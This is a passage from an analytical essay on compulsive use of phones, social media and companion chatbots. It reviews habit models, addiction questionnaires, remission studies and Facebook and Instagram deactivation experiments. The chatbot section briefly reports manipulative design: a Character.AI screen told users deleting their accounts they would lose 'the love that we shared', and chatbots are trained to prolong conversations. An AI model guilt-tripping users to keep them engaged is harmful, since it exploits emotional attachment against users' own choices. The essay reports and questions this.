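About 89% of the people with the tool set a limit low enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's consistent planner, but it fits people who know they will be tempted.

However, people sometimes sign up for restrictions for other reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts that would commit them to going to the gym. Many accepted, but the study found that this was partly because they were unsure what the contract was worth to them or had mistaken beliefs. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for twelve weeks, whereas gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar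 contract. People who set tighter limits also tended to score higher on a survey measure of phone addiction and to say they wanted to use their phones less. These are good reasons to doubt that the demand was mostly noise, though they don't establish exactly how strong the temptation is.

The limits would have cut phone use by about 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them, but people often extended them. Roughly half of the time they saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps.

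Self-set limits can even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes experiments with tasks such as five minutes on Pinterest, in which people who set themselves a limit usually spent longer than people who didn't. Only very low limits worked. Allcott and colleagues, who encouraged participants to set limits matching their ideal screen time, suspect that offering the tool alone would have achieved less.

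### From 22 minutes to 48

If use is habit-forming, 22 minutes understates what temptation does in the long run. Someone who resists temptation in May has a smaller habit stock in June, so she wants the apps less in June as well. The payment results allow a rough calculation of how much this adds, on the assumption that people ignore future habit when they choose:

1. A cut of 56 minutes in one period led to a cut of 19 in the next, so each minute given up saves another 19/56 ≈ 0.34 minutes three weeks later. In the model, this number is λρ.
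2. After the payments end, the groups differ only in their habit stocks, and the difference shrinks by a factor of ρ + λρ each period. The data give 12/19 ≈ 0.63 for this factor. Subtracting 0.34 leaves ρ ≈ 0.29.
3. If someone gives up one minute a day for good, the savings accumulate to 1 + 0.34 + (0.34 × 0.63) + (0.34 × 0.63²) and so on, which comes to about 1.9 minutes.
4. Habit therefore turns the 22 minutes into roughly 42.

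Allcott and colleagues' own estimate of ρ is 0.299, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.49. They conclude that without self-control problems, people would use the six apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than 42 minutes mainly because they start from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes, rather than the average over the whole experiment.

The 48 minutes, unlike the measured 22, is a prediction of what would happen if temptation disappeared for good. If the limits removed temptation and the habit then faded as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the three periods that followed. Instead it declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, which counts against the prediction. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that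 people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices.

There are also reasons to think the number is above 48 minutes a day. People with limits still said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5% less, compared with 15% for people without limits, so the limits may have removed only about two-fifths of the temptation. Allcott and colleagues report in their online appendix that allowing for this raises the estimate to more than 120 minutes a day. The estimate ranges from about 43 to 127 minutes across all the assumptions they tried. The model also leaves out how one person's use affects her friends' use. If Ruth's sister posts less when Ruth is online less, the total effect of temptation is larger than the sum of its effects on individuals.

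### Who overuses, and what it costs them

The average conceals big differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), attributes less than 10 minutes of use a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These figures depend on how strict a limit each person chose, so someone who didn't recognize a serious problem, and therefore set no limits, would appear to have hardly any problem. Such people probably exist, since the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

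The estimated loss to each person is small. Someone loses almost nothing from the first minute she spends because of temptation, since she was nearly indifferent about spending it. By the last such minute, she is losing value at a rate of $1.09 an hour. The average rate is half that, which over 24 minutes a day comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. For 254 million American users, the loss adds up to about $20.3 billion a year. People can still be much better off for having a product they overuse. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

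This calculation leaves out φ, the direct effect of accumulated use on well-being, because the experiment could not measure it. The omission is serious, since Becker and Murphy distinguish harmful from beneficial addictions by whether accumulated use makes a person worse off. Without φ, one can't tell whether years of scrolling are more like years of smoking or of jogging. Allcott and colleagues note that after a long period of reduced use, people might find more peace of mind or might miss their online friends.

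In surveys, participants in both treatments reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they intended. The payment raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as deactivating Facebook for four weeks did in an earlier experiment. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The payment had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

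All of these numbers come from adults who volunteered during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of them said it had increased their phone use. They were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall, though reweighting the sample to correct for such differences slightly raises the estimated effect of temptation. Short videos have also become much more popular since then. *Just One More Clip*, a working paper on short-form video, argues that the format worsens self-control because each clip ends before the temptation does. Ruth might be able to decide in a calm moment whether to start a two-hour film, but she decides whether to watch another twenty-second clip while she still feels the temptation from the last one.

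Allcott and colleagues also did not change what the apps showed people. Their results show that people overuse these apps, but not how much of the overuse is due to engagement optimization, because people might also overuse a feed sorted by date.

### How fast the habit fades

The payment results also allow a rough estimate of how long the habit lasts. If the effect shrinks by a factor of 12/19 every three weeks, it halves in

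3 × ln(0.5)/ln(12/19) ≈ 4.5 weeks

Allcott and colleagues' estimates of ρ and λ imply a similar half-life of about 4.7 weeks, though they don't report one themselves. At this rate, about 3 of the original 56 minutes would remain in the fourth month after the payments ended.

This is only an illustration, because the curve is drawn through two imprecise points. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-minute estimate runs from 6.5 to 18 minutes. If the earlier estimate of 19 minutes were exact, the half-life would be about two and a half weeks if the true later figure were 8 minutes, and about twelve weeks if it were 16. Two points also can't show whether the effect would have faded to zero or levelled off at, say, 8 minutes.

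Taken at face value, a half-life of about a month means the habit itself is easy to reverse. But temptation doesn't fade in this model, so a temporary break has no lasting effect. Suppose someone with the average participant's tastes stays off the six apps until her habit stock is gone, and then reinstalls them. According to the model, she would use them for about 78 minutes a day in the first three weeks. As the habit returned, her use would rise to 105, 122 and 133 minutes in the next three periods, and eventually to 153. With a tool that permanently removed the temptation, she would settle at about 105 instead.

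It is also uncertain whether what fades is a habit. Three weeks of lower use might have taught people that they didn't miss the apps much, which they then gradually forgot. Or people might have let online friendships lapse, which gave them less reason to return until they revived those friendships. Allcott and colleagues mention both possibilities and point out that habit formation need not be bad for people. If Ruth has spent five months finding accounts that teach her to restore furniture, her past use makes today's feed more valuable to her. Losing those accounts would make her worse off, although the model would represent their effect on her use in the same way as a craving.

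### Why the model cannot reveal lock-in

A feed could also lock people in, so that their use stays high after the original cause is gone. Allcott and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that use rises in a straight line with the habit stock, which leaves only one level at which the stock stays constant. At their estimates, everyone drifts toward that level wherever they start, so the effect of any temporary push wears off.

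Becker and Murphy suggest a curved version of the relationship, in which habit reinforces itself strongly when the stock is small and less strongly when it is large. This changes the result, because there can then be two steady levels above zero, and the lower one is unstable. A person slightly below the lower level uses less and less until she stops, while a person slightly above it uses more and more until she reaches the higher, stable level.

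Suppose that for Ruth, the unstable point is 40 minutes a day and the stable one is 90. In January she watches for 20 minutes a day and, left alone, would gradually lose interest. A tiring spring at work, or a few months of an unusually compelling feed, pushes her up to 50 and builds her habit stock past the threshold. Then work calms down or the company restores the old feed, but her use keeps rising to 90. To undo the change, she would have to keep her use low enough, for long enough, for her habit stock to fall back below the threshold.

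Becker and Murphy argue that temporary events, such as peer pressure on teenagers or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can permanently hook people in this way. They acknowledge that most veterans who were addicted to drugs in Vietnam ended their addiction after coming home.

If some people's phone use worked like this, a payment that pushed them below their threshold would permanently reduce their use. The average effect would then level off above zero, which is compatible with its fall from 19 minutes to 12. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and check whether individuals settle at two distinct levels of use. Allcott and colleagues stopped recording six weeks after the payments ended. The payments also lasted only three weeks, and most participants had been using these apps for years, so the study is weak evidence about whether those years had changed anyone's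 use irreversibly.

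## Whether compulsive use is an addiction, and how long it lasts

Psychologists who study gambling, gaming and other activities as possible addictions have followed people for years, much longer than the 2020 phone experiment did. Their findings matter here partly because many people take "addiction" to mean something that lasts or gets worse without treatment. If Ruth is addicted in that sense, she can't expect her evenings to go back to normal by themselves.

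### What the diagnostic manuals list

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association grouped gambling disorder with alcohol and drug disorders in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, making it the first addiction in the manual that involved no substance. The association listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, but the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Clinicians diagnose gaming disorder based on impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, typically over twelve months.

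Neither manual has a diagnosis for compulsive use of social media (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025, *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*). According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, there is none for companion chatbots either. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat such use as an established disorder. The lack of a diagnosis is only weak evidence that compulsive use isn't an addiction, since gaming disorder had no entry in the WHO's classification until 2019.

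### From six components to a score

Because there is no official diagnosis, researchers mostly rely on a list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who proposed that all addictions share six components. The most popular questionnaire about social media, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one question for each component. People rate how often they had each experience in the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

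| Component | Meaning | What the question asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Thinking about social media a lot, or planning to use it |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Feeling an urge for more and more |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | Failed attempts to use it less |
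| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | Restlessness when unable to use it |
| Conflict | It damages relationships, work or other activities | Harm to a job or studies |

The relapse question comes close to a direct measure of compulsive use. None of the questions measures preference change.

One rule for identifying problematic use adds up the six answers and counts a total of 19 or more as problematic. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5% of the sample scored 19 or more. Suppose Ruth gives a 5 for salience, a 5 for tolerance, a 3 for mood modification and a 2 for each of the other three. Her total is 19, so she counts as a problematic user, though she reports little loss of control and little harm.

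Other rules count how many answers pass a threshold. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* (Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk, 2022) applied four such rules to the same set of Bergen questionnaire answers from 573 British and 474 American adults.

| Who counts as addicted | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer 4 or 5 to all six questions | 0.7% | 0.2% |
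| People who answer 4 or 5 to at least four | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| People who answer 3 or more to all six | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| People who answer 3 or more to at least four | 15.0% | 11.0% |

The British rate varies more than twentyfold depending on which rule is used to score the same answers. Cheng and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because it best matches a high-scoring cluster found by a statistical procedure. That cluster contains 12% of the British sample and 9% of the American one. But the procedure and the rule both rely on answers to the same six questions, and no clinician interviewed anyone, so the match doesn't show that the people in the cluster are ill.

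This makes differences between studies hard to interpret. *Prevalence and Motives of Social Media Use among the Iranian Population* reports addiction in 23.1% of 1,800 people aged 10 to 65, using the Bergen scale. *Social Networking Addiction Among Hong Kong University Students* reports 21.5%, using a different questionnaire. Iranians and Hong Kong students may really have more trouble than Britons, but the choice of rule could account for a gap of that size. In the Hong Kong study, 44.9% of students had tried to spend less time on social media and failed. By that measure, compulsive use was about twice as common as "addiction".

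### The dispute over the label

Researchers who favour the addiction label point to people who can't stop when they want to, feel bad without the activity and go back to it after quitting. They also warn that refusing to name a real problem can leave people without help, and they have evidence that high scorers tend to be unwell. In Cheng and colleagues' British sample, people who qualified under the loosest rule were about four and a half times as likely as the rest to have probable depression, and about three times as likely to have probable anxiety.

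These are correlations from a single survey, and depression may well drive people to their phones. In 2017, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues, including Joël Billieux, argued that researchers were turning ordinary activities into disorders by copying the criteria for drug addiction. They proposed calling repeated behaviour an addiction only when it persists and causes significant distress or impairs functioning. They would exclude cases that an underlying disorder explains better, and cases where someone uses the activity to cope. On this view, if Ruth scrolls because she is depressed, she needs treatment for depression. The exclusion for coping seems too broad to me as a general test of addiction, since many people drink to cope and doctors still diagnose them with alcohol problems.

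Ciudad-Fernández, Billieux and colleagues tested the six criteria on 2,761 students in Spain with an average age of about 15. They found that salience and tolerance grouped separately from the other four criteria. Among students with similar scores on those four, the ones who scored higher on salience and tolerance reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The researchers conclude that the salience and tolerance questions measure enthusiasm, and that including them inflates the number of people counted as addicts. They also cite a satirical study that applied this kind of questionnaire to spending time with friends offline and classified 69% of participants as addicted.

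Their comparison holds the other four components fixed, so it doesn't show that preoccupied teenagers are happier overall. Salience alone looks like a weak warning sign. In Cheng and colleagues' study, British adults who rated it 4 or 5 were about twice as likely as others to have probable depression. The ratio was seven for conflict and only 1.6 for failed attempts to cut down. The last figure is imprecise, since it rises to 2.4 if ratings of 3 are included, but it suggests that many people fail to control their use without being unwell.

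Critics also argue that the label does harm. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram. Nautilus magazine reports that 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, while only about 2% had enough symptoms to count as at risk. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports that in a further study, people who first reflected on their own addiction felt less control over their use and more guilt.

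The gap between 18% and 2% depends on where one sets the threshold, as the four rules above show. People who call themselves somewhat addicted may also just mean that they use Instagram more than they would like, and the estimate that temptation accounts for 31% of popular app use suggests that many of them are right. The finding about control is more troubling for campaigners who tell the public that feeds are addictive, but feeling less in control for a few minutes is different from scrolling more over the following months.

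The two sides disagree less than the word "addiction" suggests, because both accept that some people lose control of their use and suffer for it. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues recommend questionnaires that ask about loss of control and suffering. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* likewise warns that the amount of use isn't enough to establish an addiction. The critics have a strong case against counting enthusiasm as a symptom, but that case gives no reason to doubt that compulsive use exists.

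### What people say about chatbots on Reddit

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) makes the same case about “ChatGPT addiction”. It identifies at least four questionnaires for it, all modelled on drug addiction, but finds no convincing evidence that the use they measure impairs people's control or daily functioning.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. In 125, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds they built with a chatbot. In 86, they had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking it questions. The researchers could not assign the rest to a type.

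In one account, a person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% failed attempts to cut down and 19% withdrawal. Critics regard preoccupation, the most common symptom, as enthusiasm, but the conflict and the failed attempts are harder to dismiss.

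The methods that helped people stop fit the idea that chatbots often satisfy a want people already had, although the numbers are tiny. Deleting the app or otherwise breaking the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among people hooked on roleplay, 18 of 19 reports about substitutes such as writing, drawing or other hobbies were positive. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. Twenty-two of the roleplayers described a history of excessive daydreaming, so the chatbot may have made an old want easier for them to satisfy without creating a new one.

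Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, used a much larger collection of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions, sorted them by the companion's role, and inferred signs of addiction from the text. With romantic partners, the most notable signs were using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic partners.

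However, Agarwal and colleagues replaced Griffiths's tolerance criterion with "attachment to chatbot". People can be strongly attached to a chatbot, or to a relative, without needing more and more contact. The study also included posts from r/CharacterAI, the largest companion community, only if their popularity score was above 25, which probably favours dramatic stories.

A third study, by Namvarpour and colleagues, covers 318 posts on the Character.AI forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. As Shen and colleagues summarize it, teenagers usually started using the chatbots for emotional support or creative expression, and some became too attached to them.

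Posts like these are good evidence that an experience occurs, and they can reveal problems that questionnaires omit, such as dreams of relapsing, but they can't show how common the experience is. If ten million people use companion chatbots, 334 entries could come from a few thousand compulsive users who like to write about it or from a million who rarely do. People who lost interest after a week have little reason to post. Shen and colleagues also chose their forums and search terms to find posts that fit existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it is not surprising that the symptoms they found match those definitions.

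The posts also cannot establish causes. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's announcement of Shen and colleagues' study, suggests that design is partly to blame. Users complain about specific features, including a Character.AI screen that warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". But Shen and colleagues had no comparison group of people who used the same features without trouble. The experiment on manipulative farewells is better evidence that design can prolong a conversation. Randomized trials that last for weeks can test for dependence without relying on who chooses to post.

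The most recent overview, by Impram, Szabo and colleagues (2026) in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, reviewed twelve studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct addiction. The reviewers describe a wide spectrum of involvement. That seems a fair reading of weak evidence, but it doesn't mean that the people on Reddit are fine.

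### How long the problems last

*Natural course of behavioral addictions* (Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues, 2015) examined whether such problems persist by surveying the same 4,121 adults in Ontario once a year for five years, starting in 2006. In each survey, participants reported whether over-involvement in activities such as shopping, video gaming or online chatting had caused them significant problems in the past twelve months. Few people who reported a problem kept reporting it.

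| Activity | People who ever reported a problem | In one survey only | In two | In three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online chatting | 144 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Video gaming | 201 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Shopping | 425 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Exercise | 308 | 83% | 14% | 3% |

Most of them apparently recovered without professional help. On average across the surveys, only about 5% of people with a gaming problem and 12% of those with a chatting problem said they had ever sought such help. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues conclude that these problems are fairly short-lived for most people, contrary to the view that addictions get worse unless treated.

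The participants could also keep gaming and chatting throughout. Recovery while the activity is still available is better evidence of reversibility than recovery after someone has taken it away. By the same logic, a problem that lasts while the app stays on the phone may still disappear once the app is gone.

But some of this recovery could be measurement noise. Suppose that a group of people with borderline problems never change their behaviour, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a problem each year. Over five annual surveys, about 41% of them would report one at least once. Of those, 80% would do so exactly once, 18% twice and 2% three times or more. That is close to the actual pattern for gaming and chatting, even though nobody in the example recovers. The main difference is that 8% or 9% of the real participants reported a problem at least three times, which suggests that a minority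 had a lasting one.

People who reported a gaming problem in the first survey averaged 4.1 on a scale of addiction symptoms that year, then 1.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in later surveys. People selected in a bad year will usually score better the next year even if their underlying problem is the same, which is called regression to the mean. If that were the only cause, the scores would drop once and then stay flat. The gaming scores mostly follow that pattern, but they fell again between the second and third surveys, as did the scores for chatting, so there was probably some real recovery as well. The averages also seem to count people who no longer reported a problem as having no symptoms, which would exaggerate the drop.

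Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues mention three further possibilities. Participants had to answer extra questions about each problem they reported, so they may have learned to report fewer. Taking the survey may have prompted some people to change their behaviour. Others may have swapped one problem for another, which the study didn't examine. Asking people the same questions twice within a few days would give more direct evidence, because it would show how often answers change when behaviour hasn't. Comparing the yearly answers with records of actual use would also help.

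Other studies have had mixed results. In *Co-occurrence of symptoms of substance and behavioral addictions over time*, researchers sorted people into an addiction group and a non-addiction group based on their symptoms of eleven addictions. A year later, 86% to 90% were in the same group. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Ontario results. One careless response matters less when people are asked about eleven addictions, and someone who gives up gambling but starts drinking heavily can remain in the addiction group. A general tendency toward addiction may last longer than any particular addiction.

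*No Significant Changes in Addictive and Problematic Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that average levels of problematic social media use and gaming in Hungary didn't change significantly across three surveys during the pandemic. The average can stay steady even when many individuals change, because some people may recover while others develop problems. *Compulsive sexual behavior may be more state-like than trait-like* (Horváth, Bőthe and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people over three years, suggests that compulsive sexual behaviour is closer to a passing state than a fixed trait.

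None of these studies gives a remission rate for compulsive use of today's feeds or companion chatbots. In 2006, people chatted online with other people, not with chatbots that companies had trained to prolong the conversation. The Ontario study gives reason to doubt that problems with screens usually last for years, but it does not rule out that they do for a minority of people.

### Whether adolescents differ

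The average participant in Ontario was 46, and Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues caution that adolescents may not recover as readily. In Cheng and colleagues' British sample, adults aged 18 to 34 were about four times as likely to count as addicted as those aged 50 to 65. The difference could come from age itself, or just from younger people using social media more.

The best-known study of persistence in young gamers found much more of it than was found in Ontario. Douglas Gentile and colleagues (2011) followed about 3,000 schoolchildren in Singapore for two years, and 84% of those they classed as pathological gamers at the start were still in that category at the end. Besides age, the studies differed in country, games and measurement. Gentile and colleagues used a list of symptoms, which is less noisy than a single tick-box.

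Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) published the largest recent study of American children in *JAMA*. They followed 4,285 children for four years from an average age of 10, and grouped them by how their answers to questions about addictive use changed. Addictive use of social media rose in nearly a third of the children, and addictive use of mobile phones rose in about a quarter. Children whose addictive use was high or rising were more likely to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour, whereas total screen time at the start didn't predict either. This supports the view that control over use matters more than the number of hours.

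Xiao and colleagues followed everyone, including children who had no problem at the start, so their results don't have the decline that is expected when a study selects people in an unusually bad year. But many children get their first phone and social media accounts between 10 and 14, which would make scores rise even if each child's problem were easy to reverse. The study was also observational, and distress may have led some children to use their phones compulsively.

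A stronger claim is that adolescence is a sensitive period, in which the same experience has larger or longer-lasting effects than it would at another age. Amy Orben and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in British survey data. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. But these findings concern life satisfaction rather than compulsive use or preferences, and a decline visible after one year may be gone after two. To learn whether a taste or habit acquired at 13 is harder to lose than one acquired at 40, researchers would have to take the same system away from people of both ages and keep measuring.

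## What happens when people stop using social media

Thousands of adults have stopped using social media for up to six weeks in deactivation experiments. Researchers pay or require randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a set time, then compare them with users who carry on. If someone watches videos mostly out of habit, a month off should make them watch less when they return. If they watch as much as before, a lasting change in their tastes is only one of several possible reasons.

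### How the experiment works

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, an experiment run around the 2018 US midterm elections.

1. They recruited people through Facebook ads for a study of "internet browsing", so as not to attract people with strong views about Facebook. The ads reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,743 got as far as receiving an offer. All of them said they used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day.
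2. They asked each person for the smallest payment that would persuade them to deactivate their account for four weeks.
3. A computer offered about a third of the people $102 and almost everyone else nothing. The experiment compares people in these two groups who had named a price below $102. The 580 who were offered the money had to deactivate, and the 1,081 who weren't formed the control group.
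4. A program checked people's public profile pages to see whether their accounts were active. The treatment group's accounts were off in 90% of checks, compared with 2% for the control group.
5. They surveyed everyone after the four weeks, asked about Facebook use again almost a month later, and went on checking accounts until the end of January.

The second step gives people a reason to name their true price. Suppose Ruth would need at least $60. The computer's offer doesn't depend on her answer, so she can't raise it by asking for more. If she says $90 and the offer is $75, she misses a deal that would have left her $15 better off. If she says $40 and the offer is $50, she has to give up something worth $60 to her for $50.

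Comparing only people who named less than $102 makes the two groups alike, because everyone in both would have taken the offer. But it leaves out 39% of the people who received offers, and almost a fifth of people wanted more than $500. Those left out may include both those who get the most from Facebook and those who find it hardest to stop.

Because some people don't comply, researchers divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share of time they stay off Facebook. If the groups differ by 0.08 standard deviations in happiness and the treatment group's share of time off Facebook is 88 percentage points higher, the implied effect for someone who stays off completely is 0.08/0.88 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations.

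### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment estimates how current use affects existing users, but it can't show how past use has already affected them, because both groups had already used the platform for years.

If an experiment finds that a month off social media has no effect, that result is compatible with both harmless use and a completely irreversible change. Suppose ten years of feeds had permanently spoiled Ruth's ability to enjoy a novel. A month off wouldn't restore it, so she would enjoy novels as little as someone like her in the control group, and the experiment would find no effect. It would also find no effect if feeds had never harmed her reading. When deactivation does have an effect, at least part of the platform's influence on people wears off within weeks.

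*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by Luca Braghieri and others that measured the effect of starting to use Facebook, based on its gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Students' mental health got worse by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college. Deactivation in 2018 produced an improvement of about the same size, as one would expect if the harm were reversible. But Facebook had no news feed in 2004, and the students differed from the adults studied in 2018, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

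The experiments also don't show what would happen if everyone stopped. If Ruth's friends all left with her, they might meet in person or move to another app together. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking people how much they would value other social apps if they alone had to leave TikTok, and if a ban removed everyone. People valued the other apps more under the ban.

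### Four weeks without Facebook

People who deactivated their accounts in 2018 freed up about an hour a day. They reported spending more time watching television alone, doing other solitary activities offline, and being with friends and family, and less time on other social media.

An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 and happiness by 0.08, while anxiety fell by 0.10 and depression by 0.09. When asked in daily text messages how they felt at that moment, people also reported feeling slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The overall effect is about 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. The payment may also have raised well-being, though probably not by much, because in the same data an extra $10,000 of household income was associated with only 0.027 standard deviations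 more well-being.

Leaving Facebook also had drawbacks. People knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, though their political views became less polarized. One participant, a self-described introvert, felt cut off from people they liked. Another had gone back to reading books and playing the piano, which they said they used to do every day before using their phone took up the time. Ruth might return to her novel in the same way, although one person's account can't show how often this happens.

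The researchers also compared heavy and light Facebook users without an experiment. That comparison suggested an effect on well-being about three times as large as the one the experiment found, which is a reason to discount surveys that link compulsive use to depression.

Heavy users didn't clearly gain the most from leaving. One might expect them to if the harm were concentrated among compulsive users, but heavy use isn't the same as compulsive use, and people reported their own use, often inaccurately. People who were less happy and had less of a social life offline at the start did gain more.

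### Use and price after access returned

When the four weeks ended, people in the treatment group planned to cut their future Facebook use by 21% more than the control group did. Almost a month later, they reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, or 23% less. That is about a fifth of the hour a day they had given up during the experiment. In the 2020 payment experiment, roughly the same share of the reduction remained four to six weeks after the payments ended.

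However, these figures rely partly on people's own estimates. Among iPhone users who copied the number from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant. This group was small, so the true figure for it could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a small increase. The account checks don't depend on memory, and they also show the effect fading. A week after the experiment, 11% of the treatment group had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3% of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5% and 2.5%.

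The researchers also measured whether the break changed the price people put on access to Facebook. They asked everyone how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for a second four weeks, first near the start of the experiment and again after the first four weeks. The treatment group's price fell, while the control group's rose, perhaps because Thanksgiving was approaching. The break lowered the price by $14 to $18, or about 14%.

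This drop in price reflects only the effects of the break that people hadn't expected. When they first named a price for the second month, they already knew whether they would spend the first month off Facebook. If Ruth had foreseen that a break would weaken her habit, she would have named a lower price from the start. Allcott and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to learning, or to the same projection bias that appeared in the payment experiment.

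The true fall may also be less than 14%. The treatment group asked for much more money to give up Facebook for the second month than for the first, apparently in part because they had just heard the figure of $102. If that influence wore off during the break, the amount they asked for would have fallen even if they valued Facebook as much as before. Either way, Facebook kept most of its value to them. After a month without it, they still wanted a substantial payment to give it up for another.

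### Six weeks before the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics jointly ran the largest deactivation experiment. The academics had the final say on the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

Meta placed invitations to the study at the top of people's feeds. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate for $25 a week. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them to receive $150 for staying off for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for just the first week. The results therefore show the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

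The control group was paid to deactivate for a week, so everyone had tried deactivating and knew the study was about it. On a typical day in the last five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform, compared with 15% to 20% of the group that stood to lose $150 by doing so. Some people in the second group who went back may have been unable to resist, but others may have decided that access was worth more to them than the money.

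Allcott and colleagues asked people how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the many other outcomes in the study. The average of the two effects, about 0.05, is a little over half the effect found in 2018. It is as if 3.8% of people had answered that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

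The effect of leaving Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they are worth repeating. The effects didn't clearly differ by how much people used the platform or how they felt at the start, so the larger benefit found for unhappy people in 2018 may have been due to chance.

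About a quarter of the participants also let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook cut use of the app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, essentially all of which went to other apps. At least some of the people who reported in 2018 that they had moved their time offline were probably wrong.

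The Instagram result therefore reflects the effect of replacing one feed with others more than the effect of living without feeds. If Ruth deleted her video app and watched the same kind of clips on YouTube, she would count as having quit.

### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Researchers have also run dozens of smaller trials, and reviews that pool them reach different conclusions. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pools 35 studies of 7,160 people and finds that restricting social media reduces depression by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, and raises well-being by 0.36. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pools ten trials and finds a similar reduction in depression, 0.25 standard deviations, after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

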